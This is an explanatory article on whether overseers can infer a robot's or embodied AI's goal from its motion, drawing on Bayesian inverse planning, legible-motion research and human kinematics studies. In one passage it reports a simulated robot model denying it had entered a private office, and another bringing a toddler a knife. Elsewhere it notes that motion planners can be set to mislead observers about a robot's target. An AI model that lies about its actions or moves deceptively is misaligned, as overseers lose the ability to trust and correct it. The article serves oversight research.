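# Can human overseers infer an embodied agent's goals from its motion?

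## What does it mean to infer a robot's goal from its motion?

Inferring a goal from motion means working out what an agent is trying to achieve from how it moves. People routinely do this with one another, and they also do it with embodied agents, which are AI systems that act through a body, such as an arm, a car or a humanoid, in the physical world or a simulation of it. An observer is any person or program that watches a robot and infers something from its behaviour. The important observer for safety is the overseer, the person responsible for noticing when a robot is pursuing the wrong goal and for stepping in.

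A robot arm fixed to a table has two bottles in front of it, one to the left and one to the right, and has just begun to reach. A supervisor who has to say what the arm is doing could answer that it is going for the right-hand bottle, clearing the table, or working fast and accepting a few drops. All three could be true at once because they answer different questions.

### Target, task and objective

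The target is the object or place a movement is heading for, here one bottle or the other. *Robot Planning with Mathematical Models of Human State and Action* (Dragan, 2017) uses this case, an arm reaching for one of two bottles, to model what a person watching comes to believe. Targets are comparatively easy to identify because they are physical things in plain view, there are usually only a few of them, and the observer can see which one it was when the gripper closes on it.

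The task is the job the movement is part of. An arm that picks up the right-hand bottle may be about to put it in a crate or pour a drink, and the two movements can be identical until the bottle is lifted. So the observer has to wait longer or use other clues, such as an empty glass nearby or the way the hand grips the bottle. Grip is a weaker clue than it seems, though. Dragan describes people who pick up a mug in whatever way is most comfortable at that moment, even though they will have to change their grip before they can set it down on a shelf. The grip of a robot that plans only one step ahead would reveal just as little about its task.

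The objective is what the robot optimises across situations, including its trade-offs, which in this scene are between speed and spills. Watching the whole reach is not enough to identify the objective, because it also covers what the robot would have done if the bottle had been fuller or the glass nearer the edge. If the bottle is capped, an arm that gives great weight to avoiding spills will move just like one that gives it none. Dragan summarises a similar case in driving, a study in which an autonomous car had to convey its driving style to people. A merge well away from other traffic would have revealed little, so the planning software chose a scene in which the car's best path cut in close ahead of another car. This path showed that the car's objective put efficiency above safety.

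There are also far more possible objectives than the two hypotheses that two bottles allow. An objective is a set of weights, one for each feature that counts for or against a movement (time taken, liquid lost, distance from people's hands), and each weight can take any value. Dragan describes the space of such weights as continuous and high-dimensional. When she and her colleagues wanted a robot car to work out what human drivers were optimising, they sorted drivers into a fixed set of styles beforehand and had the car choose among them instead of searching the whole space.

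A robot may reach slowly because its objective penalises spills heavily, the bottle is heavy, its motor is weak, or its camera image is poor. Dragan reports that people took the timing of a robot's movements as a sign of how confident it was and how much its load weighed.

In everyday speech, people use "goal" to mean a target, a task or an objective. This causes confusion when someone takes evidence that people can name a robot's target as evidence that they can tell what it is optimising.

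### From movement to belief

An observer sees a robot's trajectory, the path its body takes through space and time. The robot chooses each action by following a policy, a programmed or learned rule for what to do next given what it senses. The observer never sees the policy, only the trajectories it produces in the situations that happen to arise.

A reward function is a formula that assigns a number to each combination of situation and action, with higher numbers for better ones. Researchers usually write an objective as the sum of these numbers over a whole movement, which a planner tries to maximize. Engineers write the formula into some robots' software, but where the software contains no such formula, a reward function is at most a compact description of what the policy tends to do.

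Candidate goals are the possible goals an observer chooses among. The prior belief is how probable the observer thinks each candidate is before the arm moves, and the posterior belief is how probable the observer thinks each one is after seeing some of the movement.

Dragan models the step from prior to posterior with Bayes' rule. For each candidate goal, the observer estimates how likely the movement would be if that were the real goal, multiplies that likelihood by the prior, and rescales the results to add up to one. The likelihoods are based on the assumption that the robot is roughly efficient. P(trajectory | goal) is proportional to exp(R), where R is the total reward that the trajectory earns under that goal. A wasteful path is therefore possible but improbable, and its probability falls as the waste increases.

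While a robot's arm is still reaching, an observer has seen only part of its trajectory and must account for every way it could finish. Dragan and her colleagues studied the reverse case, in which a robot predicts what a person is reaching for. They found that a standard approximation, Laplace's method, makes the sum over possible completions manageable when the unknown is a target. Roughly speaking, the method uses the best way of finishing the movement to represent all the others.

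Some invented numbers show the arithmetic. Suppose the arm has swung a little to the right. If it is going for the right-hand bottle, the path so far plus the best finish takes 0.1 units more effort than the best path from the start. If it is going for the left-hand bottle, the excess is 1.2 units. The likelihoods are then in the ratio exp(−0.1) to exp(−1.2), or about 0.90 to 0.30. An observer who began at even odds is now 75% sure of the right-hand bottle. Another observer, who began 90% sure of the left-hand bottle, perhaps because the arm had taken it nearly every time that day, now gives the right-hand one only 25%. Both reasoned correctly from the same motion, so much of what seems to be reading a robot's movement may really be knowledge of its habits and surroundings.

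The same rule can also be used to infer objectives, at least in theory. If the candidate goals are sets of reward weights instead of two bottles, and the observer sees whole trajectories, the calculation becomes a form of inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from observed behaviour.

### What would count as a reliable answer

If a robot arm is reaching for one of two bottles, a supervisor who names the right one 60% of the time has done only slightly better than chance. With ten bottles, the same 60% would be impressive, since random guessing would score 10%. Guessing can score higher when the robot reaches for some bottles more often than others. If the arm takes the left-hand bottle nine times in ten, always answering "left" scores 90% but misses every case in which the arm goes the other way, and those may be the cases an overseer is there to catch. An accuracy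 figure should therefore be reported with the score that guessing would have achieved and the observer's accuracy on the rare cases.

The overseer also has to infer the goal early enough to act on it. Once the gripper has closed on the bottle, anybody can tell that the bottle was the goal, but the overseer can no longer prevent the grasp. Waiting makes the inference more accurate but leaves less time to act, and how much time an overseer needs depends on what the robot is holding and how fast it moves. An accuracy of 80% is therefore much more useful a quarter of the way through a reach than near the end.

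An overseer's confidence also matters, because she acts on how sure she feels. Statisticians call an observer calibrated if, for example, about 80% of the answers she gives with 80% confidence are right. If an overseer stops the arm whenever she is 90% sure that it is heading for the wrong bottle, but is right in only 60% of those cases, four in ten of her stops will be mistakes. An overseer with too little confidence in sound judgements will stand by while the arm picks up the wrong thing.

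These measures are easiest to apply when the observer picks from a list of possible goals, but the list may omit the true one. Bayes' rule divides belief only among the listed goals. A goal that nobody thought of has a prior of zero, and no amount of evidence can raise it. If the arm is reaching for a cloth behind two bottles and the observer's list includes only the bottles, the observer may grow steadily more certain that the goal is whichever bottle is nearer the cloth.

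Experimenters have good reason to give observers a list of possible goals, because it makes answers easy to score. An overseer seldom has such a list, and the faults that worry her most are probably ones nobody wrote down in advance. Without a list, the observer has to come up with the goal unaided, which is harder. The answers are also harder to score, because "tidying up" and "moving the right-hand bottle to the crate" may both correctly describe the same reach.

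How reliably an observer can infer a robot's goal depends on the robot as well as the observer. The uses of Bayes' rule so far assume that the robot moves only to achieve its objective and informs the observer only by accident. Such movements can be poor evidence of the goal. Dragan gives an example in which a robot learns from demonstrations on a simple map with places of high and low reward. An expert goes straight to the nearest high-reward place, so the robot has trouble learning that another place is worth as much. A teacher who knows that the robot is learning visits both.

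A robot can also move in a way that helps an observer infer its goal, which roboticists call legible motion. In the bottle study, the planning software chose the trajectory that would most strengthen an observer's belief in the true target. The arm swung further to the right than it needed to, and participants inferred the target faster. The same method can produce misleading motion if the software is set to convey the left-hand bottle while the arm is heading for the right-hand one. A wide swing to the right is strong evidence for the right-hand bottle if the designers built the robot to help observers, but it may indicate the left-hand bottle if they built it to mislead. The observer may be unable to tell from the swing alone which kind of robot she is watching.

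### Robots run by general models

An engineer can read a robot's hand-written program to find out where its arm is going, but a learned policy has no line of code that states this. An interviewee in Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots, and they beat it* describes the usual training method: someone steers the robot through a task by remote control hundreds of times, and engineers train a model on the results, after which the robot can do the task. Dragan expected in 2017 that understanding and checking robots' reward functions would matter more to users as robots grew more complex, and in late 2026 there are several reasons to agree.

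Google DeepMind introduced Gemini Robotics 2.5 on 10 November 2026. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) describes it as the company's most capable vision-language-action model, a type of neural network that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (凤凰网, 2026), an article on a Chinese news site, reports a pilot on working Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany. Humanoid robots picked metal brackets out of bulk bins and sorted them into containers in the order required for production, with a 96% success rate, though Google DeepMind did not disclose the number of trials. Another model tracked the overall workflow while Gemini Robotics 2.5 controlled the arms and hands. Someone watching the hands would therefore have been able to identify each target fairly well, but would have learned much less about the plan that determined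 their order.

General-purpose language models now control robots too. In Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), published on 25 November, such models operated a simulated humanoid in ten household and industrial tasks. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of 100 test episodes, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 with 43. Two of the tasks involve pouring water from a kettle, but the robot may spill at most 5% when making pour-over coffee and 20% when watering plants. A robot that spills 10% has therefore failed the coffee task but may have passed the plant task. An observer could not infer these limits from the motion, because they are set in the scoring rules. No model finished with any laundry in the washing machine, so an observer who had not read the instruction would have had to infer that task from failed attempts.

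Clumsiness and a wrong goal can look alike in a robot, and confusing them can have serious consequences. *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026) tested five Claude models in six everyday situations, first as written hypotheticals and then at the controls of a simulated robot. In writing, the models nearly always behaved well. At the controls, they often failed to understand their surroundings, and Claude Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulations. The researchers designed these simulations to bring out failures, so the figures don't estimate how often they would happen in a real home. An overseer should stop a robot from delivering the knife whatever the explanation, but a robot that has misread the scene needs a different repair from one with a bad objective, and the arm may follow the same path in both cases. Asking the robot is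 not a reliable way to find out which it is, since Claude Fable 5.1 denied having entered a private office in 62 of 100 simulations when it knew or suspected that it had.

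## How do people read goals from movement?

People readily see goals in moving things, even in things that have none. For *An Experimental Study of Apparent Behavior* (1944), the psychologists Heider and Simmel made a film of about two and a half minutes by shifting cardboard figures slightly between exposures. In the film, a large triangle, a small triangle and a disc move around a rectangle with a side that opens like a door. The researchers showed it to 34 students and asked them to write down what happened. One student described it almost entirely in geometrical terms. The other 33 wrote about living beings, usually people, and 19 of them told a connected story.

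A second group of 36 was told to treat the figures as people, and their answers were very similar. All but one described the large triangle as aggressive, bad-tempered, domineering or the like. Thirty-three thought the disc went into the house for protection or to get away from the fight, and half the group told a story about two men fighting over a woman.

Agreement like this doesn't show that the viewers were accurate, because a cardboard triangle has no actual temper. Heider and Simmel wanted to know which features of the film led to which interpretation, not whether the interpretations were correct. They learned most about this by showing the film backwards to another 44 students. Nearly all of them still saw human actions, but their stories varied much more. In the original, the large triangle moves round the house behind the other two shapes, and almost everyone saw it chasing them.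 In reverse, the pair moves behind the large triangle. Of the nine students who clearly put one side in charge, four saw the pair chasing the triangle and five saw the triangle leading the pair. The four who saw a chase had already decided that the triangle was timid, cautious or guilty, while most of the five who saw it leading thought it was a bully or a dictator.

The disc's entry into the house was just as ambiguous. Some viewers thought it was hiding, while others thought the large triangle had pushed it in. They relied on what happened before and after to decide. Heider and Simmel concluded that "we cannot read off the motivation from the movements themselves."

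### The principle of rational action

Even infants seem to see goals in movement. Researchers often test this by habituation, in which they show an infant the same event until the infant loses interest, then change something and time how long the infant looks. The philosopher Pierre Jacob describes such an experiment in *What Do Mirror Neurons Contribute to Human Social Cognition?* (2008). Infants between five and eight months old watched a hand reach for and grasp an object. They then looked longer when the hand reached for a different object than when it took a different path to the same one, which suggests that they had registered the target more than the route.

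*Taking the intentional stance at 12 months of age* (Gergely, Nádasdy and colleagues, 1995) reports habituation results indicating that one-year-olds expect an agent to move rationally towards its goal. *Teleological origins of mentalistic action explanations* (1998) extends the claim to nine-month-olds watching an abstract computer-animated figure. To show how little the infant has to assume, it gives two answers to why the chicken crossed the road, "to get to the other side" and "because it wanted to be on the other side". Only the second mentions the chicken's mind. The researchers call the first teleological because it explains the action by the state of affairs it leads to, and they think infants start with this kind of explanation.

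Both answers depend on the principle of rational action, the assumption that an agent takes an efficient path to its goal, given its circumstances. Suppose a shape goes round a wall and stops beside a circle. An observer can infer that the shape was trying to reach the circle, because that goal makes sense of the path. If somebody then removes the wall, she should expect the shape to go straight to the circle, and a second detour should surprise her. If she knows the goal and sees an unexplained detour, she may suspect a hidden obstacle. The infant studies found all three kinds of inference, about goals, actions and surroundings.

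The origin of this ability is less clear. *Teleological and referential understanding of action in infancy* (Csibra, 2003) defends the efficiency account against theories that infants identify goal-directed actions from cues in the motion itself. Liu and Spelke (2016) report that five-year-olds explain people's actions by assuming that people plan for the most reward at the least cost, but they leave open how this assumption originates in infancy.

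### Inverse planning

Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, turned the principle into a model that predicts how strongly people will believe that an agent has each goal. Inverse planning reverses the process of finding an efficient path to a goal. The observer starts with the path and works out which goal would make it efficient, weighing the candidates by Bayes' rule, as with the two bottles.

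The model penalizes each step by the distance it covers, and standing still as much as moving one square, so a sensible agent takes the shortest route to its goal. Like Dragan's model of the observer, this one allows for some inefficiency. It makes the probability of each step proportional to exp(βV), where V is minus the expected total penalty for that step and the rest of the journey, and β sets how strictly the agent keeps to the best route. If a step adds two squares' worth of travel, the agent is a little over a third as likely to take it as the best step when β is 0.5, and about one fifty-fifth as likely when β is 2. An observer who sees the agent take that step when β is 2 has good reason to doubt her guess about its goal.

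Baker and colleagues tested the model on 16 people, who watched a dot move through a simple maze, seen from above. Participants were told that the dots were intelligent aliens, each heading for one of three places marked A, B and C. A was in the top right corner and B in the bottom right, and a wall stood between them and the start. Each animation paused before the alien arrived, and participants rated how likely each goal was. The 99 clips varied in their walls, routes and pauses.

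The most revealing clips had a gap in the wall. When the wall was solid, an alien heading for either A or B had to go round the end of it, so participants who saw it do this thought the two goals about equally likely. When the wall had a gap, the short way to B was through it. Participants who saw the alien go round anyway took this unused route into account and rated A nearly twice as likely as B, even at a point where the alien's last few steps suited both goals equally well.

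The researchers compared four models of how participants made their judgements. The first assumed that the alien had a single fixed goal, the second allowed the goal to change along the way, and the third allowed one stop before the final goal. The fourth was a rule of thumb, involving very little planning, that the goal is probably whatever the alien has just moved towards. In a second experiment, 16 other people saw the whole path and then judged what the alien's goal had been at an earlier point. In a third, 23 people watched an alien make up to four journeys and judged which of two routes it would take from a new starting place. The table gives the correlation between each model's predictions and people's average ratings, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

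| Model | Judging the goal during the movement | Judging an earlier goal afterwards | Predicting a new route |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed goal | 0.82 | 0.57 | −0.03 |
| Goal that can change | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| Possible stop on the way | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| Latest direction only | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.54 |

The rule of thumb did almost as well as the best model in the first experiment, so the high correlations alone are not much evidence that people do anything as elaborate as inverse planning. The four models gave similar answers for most clips because an alien's last step usually pointed where its whole path had been leading. The clips with a gap are better evidence, because the rule of thumb rated A and B about equal in those clips and people did not.

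The fixed-goal model failed for a different reason. It could account for a change of direction only as a mistake by the alien, and it fitted people's answers best with β at 0.5, which makes the alien rather careless. In the same experiment, the model with changing goals fitted best with β at 2. People apparently took a change of direction as a change of goal more readily than as a mistake.

An observer can explain any path, however erratic, by assuming enough stops along the way, and overseers of robots face the same problem. Baker and colleagues give the example of someone who strays a little from the direct route home from work, perhaps for an errand and perhaps for no reason. An errand is much more likely if the same person goes several blocks out of the way at the same spot every day, or passes through that spot when coming home from the doctor's instead of the office. Participants in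 the third experiment reasoned this way. They inferred a stop when the detour was long, and became surer when journeys from different starting places all went through the same square. An overseer therefore has little reason to worry about an odd swing of a robot's arm unless it recurs from several starting positions.

All these correlations measure agreement with other people, averaged over small groups, rather than how often an observer would be right about a real agent. The experimenters also made the task easier than usual in the first experiment by telling participants that the aliens were heading for goals and marking the three possibilities on the screen. Their models assumed that the alien knew the whole maze, though they sketch a broader version in which an agent acts on what it has been able to perceive. A robot, for example, may go round a wall because it failed to detect the gap,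 and an observer who assumes it saw the gap will wrongly rule out B.

### What a reaching hand gives away

In the mazes, different goals were in different places. A person reaching for a bottle may be about to drink from it or pour from it, and the target is the same either way. The reach could still differ slightly, because people prepare for what they are going to do next. The review *The visible face of intention* traces the evidence for this back to an experiment in which people grasped a disk and then either threw it or fitted it carefully into place. They spent longer slowing down their reach when they were going to fit it.

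In *Decoding intentions from movement kinematics*, Cavallo, Koul and colleagues (2016) tested both whether a movement contains information about a person's intention and whether observers can use it. They attached reflective markers to the right hands of 17 people, who reached for a bottle either to drink from it or to pour water into a small glass. From the recordings, they calculated 16 features of each reach, such as wrist height, at ten points in time. A statistical classifier using these features assigned 92.3% of the movements to the right intention, compared with about 50% expected from guessing.

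The researchers then showed people videos of the same reaches, which stopped when the fingers touched the bottle. The first 18 observers saw 100 movements chosen as typical of drinking or pouring. Their average score was 0.608 on a measure that combines answers with confidence, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Another 17 observers saw a full set of 256 movements, both typical and untypical. They averaged 0.531, which was not reliably better than guessing, and got 51.9% of their answers right. The classifier had the advantage of exact measurements and labelled examples to learn from, but even so, the observers could not use most of the information in these reaches.

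Observers seem to rely on a few cues. Cavallo and colleagues fitted a decision tree to the first group's answers and found that one of the strongest cues was the height of the wrist 70% of the way through the reach. A low wrist suggested pouring, and a high one suggested drinking. The researchers then used the tree to pick 100 new movements that they expected people to find easy, and a third group of observers identified 67.7% of them correctly. This result is good evidence that the tree had identified cues people use, but it is a poor estimate of how well people would read movements that had not been selected for being easy.

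In later studies, people's accuracy also depends heavily on which movements they see. In *Action Observation Areas Represent Intentions From Subtle Kinematic Features*, observers correctly identified 74% of reaches to drink and 73% of reaches to pour, close to what a decision-tree model had predicted. *Doing It Your Way* finds that some people's style of movement is harder to read than others'. An overseer cannot choose to see only the clearest movements and may have to judge an unfamiliar style.

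*Adults Do Not Distinguish Action Intentions Based on Movement Kinematics* (Rutkowska, Meyer and Hunnius, 2021) used a more ordinary scene. Its videos showed the upper body of someone sitting across a table and reaching for a cup, either to drink from it or to move it. The four actors used four different cups and wore hats so that their eyes would not reveal their intention. In the first experiment, 30 observers had a median accuracy of 50.8%, which the researchers considered very weak evidence that people could tell the intentions apart. They then ran a preregistered online replication with 50 people, who were told to attend to the arm and hand. Mean accuracy was 46.9%, slightly below the 50% expected from guessing.

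Rutkowska and colleagues did not measure the actors' movements, so the reaches may have differed too little for anyone to tell them apart. But they also describe an experiment by Naish and colleagues in which observers could not predict the next action even though the reaches differed according to what the person was about to do. Observers did best when they saw the movement from the front and worst from above.

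Together, these studies suggest that people can sometimes tell what a hand is about to do if the movement is a clear example and there are only two options. When movements haven't been selected for clarity, people do little better than chance. A program that measures the movement may do much better than a person, at least once it has learned from examples where the intention is known.

### One movement, opposite intentions

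Even a perfect reading of someone's hand movements might not reveal their intention. In the 1990s neuroscientists discovered mirror neurons in macaque monkeys, brain cells that fire both when the monkey performs an action with its hand or mouth and when it sees another animal or a person do the same. Some researchers proposed that people understand each other through a similar process, in which the observer's brain replays a movement and so recovers the intention behind it. In *The motor theory of social cognition* (2005), Pierre Jacob and the neuroscientist Marc Jeannerod argued that replaying a movement is neither sufficient nor necessary for knowing what someone has in mind.

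Their best-known argument borrows Dr Jekyll and Mr Hyde. As Jacob retells it, Jekyll is a surgeon who removes the appendixes of anaesthetised patients. Hyde, the same man, makes exactly the same scalpel movements on victims who are paralysed but awake, because he enjoys their pain. An observer who replayed the movement might recover what Jacob calls the motor intention, the command to move the hand in this way, but she would not learn whether the man meant to heal or to hurt. Even pressing a light switch can serve the intention to turn the light on or to turn it off, depending on whether it was already on.

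Jacob uses animated shapes to argue that replaying a movement is not necessary either. Twelve-month-old infants preferred a shape that had seemed to help a circle up a slope to one that had seemed to hinder it, and they could hardly have matched a triangle's movements to their own muscles. Jacob also describes an experiment in which people moved an arm while watching a human or a robot move differently. The human's movements disturbed their own, but the robot's did not. If people needed their bodies to respond in this way to see a goal, robots should be hard to read. The experiments with shapes suggest that people don't need this response, which is encouraging for those who watch robots.

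One reply to the Jekyll and Hyde argument is that observers don't see movements in isolation. In *Grasping the intentions of others with one's own mirror neuron system* (2005), Iacoboni, Molnar-Szakacs and colleagues scanned people's brains while they watched a hand grasp a mug. The mug stood either among things laid out for tea, which suggested that the person was going to drink, or among the remains of tea, which suggested that the person was going to clear up. A region thought to contain mirror neurons was more active when people saw the grasp in one of these scenes than when they saw it alone, and more active for drinking than for clearing up. The researchers took this as evidence that the motor system itself works out intentions.

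This reply is a concession that movement alone is not enough, since much of the information about the intention now comes from the table. Jacob thinks all of it may come from there, because people could have predicted the next action from the teapot and cookies, and their mirror neurons could have responded to a prediction already made elsewhere in the brain. Iacoboni and colleagues also define intention narrowly: "To ascribe an intention is to infer a forthcoming new goal." But Jekyll and Hyde do the same thing next, so inferring that goal would not distinguish them. Context would help only if the observer could see a relevant difference, and a patient under anaesthetic may look much like a victim who cannot move.

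Cavallo and colleagues reply that philosophers and psychologists had assumed, without measuring any movements, that one movement fits many intentions. When researchers did measure movements, reaching to pour differed from reaching to drink. This is a fair objection to the assumption as a general claim about people. But Cavallo and colleagues accept that context probably narrows the possibilities before the hand moves, and they gave their observers only two intentions to choose between.

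The evidence from the bottle experiments also comes from intentions that lead to different actions. Someone about to pour from a bottle has to move it differently from someone about to drink from it, so it makes sense that they reach for it differently. Jekyll and Hyde have no such reason to hold the scalpel differently, because they are going to make the same cut. Hyde's cruelty might make his hand slightly rougher, but the bottle experiments give no reason to think that's likely.

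## What makes a robot's motion easy to read?

The people who reached for bottles in those experiments had no reason to make their intentions clear, but a robot's designers can choose how it reaches so that its target is easier to infer. In *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion*, Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013) argued that moving as people expect differs from showing where the robot is going, and that the two often conflict. Roboticists had often assumed that people would understand a robot's intentions if it moved as they expected. Dragan and Srinivasa (2014) give a fuller account of the theory in *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*.

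### Legible and predictable motion

Legible motion lets an observer quickly and confidently infer the correct target. Predictable motion matches what an observer expects once she knows the target. Dragan and Srinivasa compare legible motion to the neat handwriting people use when somebody else has to read it, and predictable motion to the less careful handwriting one expects in a diary.

Suppose a robot arm is reaching for the right-hand of two bottles. An observer who knows the target will expect the arm to move straight to it. If the bottles are close together, though, the first part of that path would work almost as well for reaching the left-hand bottle, so an observer who doesn't know the target learns little from it. Swinging the arm out to the right lets that observer identify the target sooner, but it looks odd to someone who already knew.

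*Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion* (Goyal, Stratton and Mavrogiannis, 2026) defines the most predictable path as the one with the highest P(path | target), and the most legible path as the one with the highest P(target | path). The same path can be both if an efficient movement towards the true target would make no sense for any other target. For example, a robot going to one end of a corridor doesn't need to exaggerate its motion, because a robot going to the other end would set off in the opposite direction.

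An overseer usually needs legible motion more than predictable motion, because she is watching to find out what the target is.

### The observer model

To plan a legible reach, the robot's software needs a model of what an observer will believe. Dragan and Srinivasa base theirs on the principle of rational action. They give each path a penalty, C, which is higher for more wasteful paths and corresponds to −R, where R is the reward in the earlier bottle example. A path's predictability score is exp(−C), so the most predictable path to a target is the one with the lowest penalty.

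Suppose the robot's hand started at S and has now reached Q, and G is one of the candidate targets. Bayes' rule gives

P(G | path so far) ∝ P(path so far | G) × P(G)

where P(G) is the prior and ∝ means "is proportional to".

The next step is to calculate the probability of the path so far for each target. As in the earlier bottle example, a path's probability falls exponentially as its cost C rises, so P(path) is proportional to exp(−C).

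P(path so far | G) is the total probability, given goal G, of all paths from S to G that begin with the stretch the observer has seen. Since costs add up along a path, the stretch from S to Q contributes a factor of exp(−C[S→Q]). P(path so far | G) equals this factor times a sum over every route from Q to G, divided by a sum over every route from S to G.

Laplace's method then lets the cheapest route stand in for each sum. V_G(Q) is the cost of the cheapest route from Q to G, and V_G(S) is the cost of the cheapest route from S to G. The sums become exp(−V_G(Q)) and exp(−V_G(S)), apart from a constant that cancels if the cost function is quadratic. The result is

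P(G | path so far) ∝ P(G) × exp(−C[S→Q] − V_G(Q)) / exp(−V_G(S))

The top of the fraction covers the robot's path so far plus the best possible route from there to the target. The bottom covers the best route to the target from the start. A target therefore becomes less likely the bigger the detour the robot would have taken to reach it.

The denominator also makes B less likely when the robot doesn't use a gap in a maze wall, because the gap shortens the best route from the start to B.

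The term C[S→Q] is the same for every target, so it disappears when the probabilities are rescaled. Only the start and the hand's present position affect the result. The model therefore predicts that an observer will assign the same probabilities to the targets whether the hand zigzags to Q or moves there smoothly, although a real observer might well wonder why it zigzagged.

### A worked example

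A robot's hand starts at (0, 0), with one target at (1, 4) and another at (−1, 4). The observer thinks the two targets are equally likely, and the cost of a motion is the length of its path. Dragan and Srinivasa's example uses a cost based on squared speed, but path length is easier to calculate by hand.

Both targets are 4.12 units from the start. If the hand goes straight for the right-hand target, it is at (0.5, 2) halfway along, having travelled 2.06 units. It is then 2.06 units from the right-hand target and 2.50 from the left-hand one. Going to the right-hand target via this point wastes no distance, while going to the left-hand one wastes 0.44 units. The likelihoods are therefore exp(0) = 1 and exp(−0.44) = 0.65. The probability of the right-hand target is 1/1.65, or about 0.61, so the observer has learned little by the halfway point.

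Now suppose the hand bends to the right and passes through (1.5, 2). It has travelled 2.50 units and is 2.06 units from the right-hand target and 3.20 from the left-hand one. The waste is 0.44 units for the right-hand target and 1.58 for the left-hand one. The probability of the right-hand target rises to about 0.76, and the whole path to that target is about 11% longer than the straight one.

To compare whole movements, Dragan and Srinivasa use a legibility score:

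legibility = ∫ P(true target | path up to time t) f(t) dt / ∫ f(t) dt

This is the average probability of the true target over the movement, weighted by f(t). They suggest f(t) = T − t, where T is the total duration, so that early moments count for more. If both reaches take four seconds at a steady speed, the probability of the right-hand target after one, two and three seconds is 0.54, 0.61 and 0.73 on the straight path, and 0.60, 0.73 and 0.80 on the bent path. With weights of 3, 2 and 1, the averages are 0.59 for the straight path and 0.68 for the bent one. The full score applies this weighting to every moment of the reach.

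### How far to exaggerate

Dragan and Srinivasa's software starts with the most predictable path and adjusts it in small steps, each of which raises the legibility score. These adjustments make the path swing to one side, and the swing is bigger when the targets are closer together. Exaggeration like this is a standard technique in animation, but the software wasn't explicitly programmed to use it.

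The score can keep rising even as the detour becomes excessive. In the worked example, bending through (3, 2) gives the right-hand target a probability of 0.84 but makes the path 56% longer. Bending through (10, 2) gives 0.88 and makes the path nearly five times as long. Dragan and Srinivasa prove that with two targets and their squared-speed cost, a wider swing always improves the score, so the score alone sets no limit on how far the software bends the path.

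A person watching a robot's hand travel far off to the right would probably conclude that the robot had broken down or was doing something else. The model leaves out this possibility because its observer can choose only between the listed targets. That observer would still favor the right-hand target, since even an absurd path makes more sense for that target than for the left-hand one.

Suppose the observer in the example also considers a third explanation, "something else", and gives it a fixed likelihood of 0.1 whatever the hand does. A straight reach then gives the right-hand target a probability of 0.57 at the halfway point. Bending the reach through (1.5, 2) raises this to 0.68, but bending it through (3, 2) lowers it to 0.45, slightly below the probability of "something else".

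Dragan and Srinivasa's solution is to limit the cost of the path, so that C ≤ β. (This β is unrelated to the one in Baker and colleagues' model.) They call the paths within the limit a trust region because the observer model is trustworthy only there. In the worked example, a limit of 4.6 would allow the bend through (1.5, 2), with a cost of 4.56, and rule out the one through (3, 2), with a cost of 6.43. Designers can find a suitable limit by showing people wider and wider swings until the extra width stops helping, as Dragan and Srinivasa did in an experiment. They acknowledge that the limit keeps the software from choosing paths where the model fails but doesn't correct the model.

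Exaggeration does not help when a target has others on both sides. If a third target is added at (0, 4), between the first two, its probability is 0.36 when the hand is halfway along the straight path to it, barely better than one in three. Bending the path through (1.5, 2) lowers this to 0.30 and raises the right-hand target's probability to 0.53. A bend to the left misleads the observer in the same way, so the straight path is the best the robot can do. An overseer watching a robot pick from a crowded shelf may therefore have to wait until late in the reach to tell which item it is reaching for, even if its designers have made its motion as legible as they can.

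Legibility can also conflict with the designers' other goals. When Dragan and Srinivasa added an obstacle and a penalty for coming close to it, the legible path passed much nearer the obstacle than the predictable one, because a path on that side made the target clearer. Someone trying to infer the robot's objective from this path might wrongly conclude that it put little weight on avoiding collisions.

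### What the model takes for granted

The model assumes that the observer has a known list of possible targets, that the designers know which quantity she expects the robot to minimise, and that she can see the whole movement. Later researchers have relaxed all three assumptions to some extent.

Observers do not always need to know a robot's destination. Goyal and colleagues point out that a pedestrian who meets a robot in a hallway mainly needs to know which side it will pass on. Driving straight down the middle makes the robot's destination obvious but does not show which side it will take. The researchers therefore used the two passing sides as the possible goals instead of destinations, and people who met the robot moved more smoothly. Bastarache, Nielsen and Smith (2023), in *On Legible and Predictable Robot Navigation in Multi-Agent Environments*, had already extended the definitions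 to moving goals, such as the space on one side of a walking person.

In *Legible Shared Autonomy* (2026), the robot has no goal of its own and helps the person steering it. Its motion has to show its estimate of what that person wants and how certain the estimate is.

Persiani and Hellström (2026), in *Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners*, apply the same reasoning to sequences of actions, with tasks as the candidate goals. For each goal, they divide the cost of the best plan by the cost of the best plan that includes the actions seen so far. If a robot could have made tea in four steps, but will now need five in total, counting those already taken, the ratio for tea is 0.8. In the observer model, a higher ratio makes a goal more likely. In their tests, clearer plans generally had higher costs, and some kinds of task allowed larger gains in clarity than others.

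All these methods still need somebody to write the list, so they are no help with a goal that is missing from it.

It is also hard to know which cost function an observer has in mind. Dragan and Srinivasa asked five people without technical training how they expected a two-armed robot called HERB to reach for an object with another object nearby. All five imagined different movements. One thought HERB's hand was so big that it would knock over the other object if it reached straight for the target, and another expected it to grasp from above. Designers could try to learn each observer's expectations from movements she demonstrates, or let her become familiar with the robot. Dragan and Srinivasa report that familiarity helped with their own cost function but helped much less with others that produced less natural movements.

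Persiani and Hellström describe the underlying difficulty as one of nested beliefs. The robot's software has to plan with a model of what the observer believes about the robot, and the observer may be wrong about what the robot can do. If a stiff joint forces an arm to swing wide to reach a bottle, an observer who doesn't know about the joint will take the swing as a sign of where the arm is going.

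*SLOT-V* (Wallkötter, Chetouani and Castellano, 2022) replaces the handwritten cost with a neural network. The network scores how strongly each point on a path suggests a given target, and adding up these scores gives a probability for each target. It scores one target at a time, relative to that target's position, and it still worked when the researchers changed the number of targets or moved them. Designers could train it by showing people many movements, asking them to guess the target, and adjusting the network until its probabilities matched how often people chose each target. The researchers instead trained it on the outputs of earlier handwritten models, so their results show that it can imitate those models, but not whether it would predict people's guesses any better.

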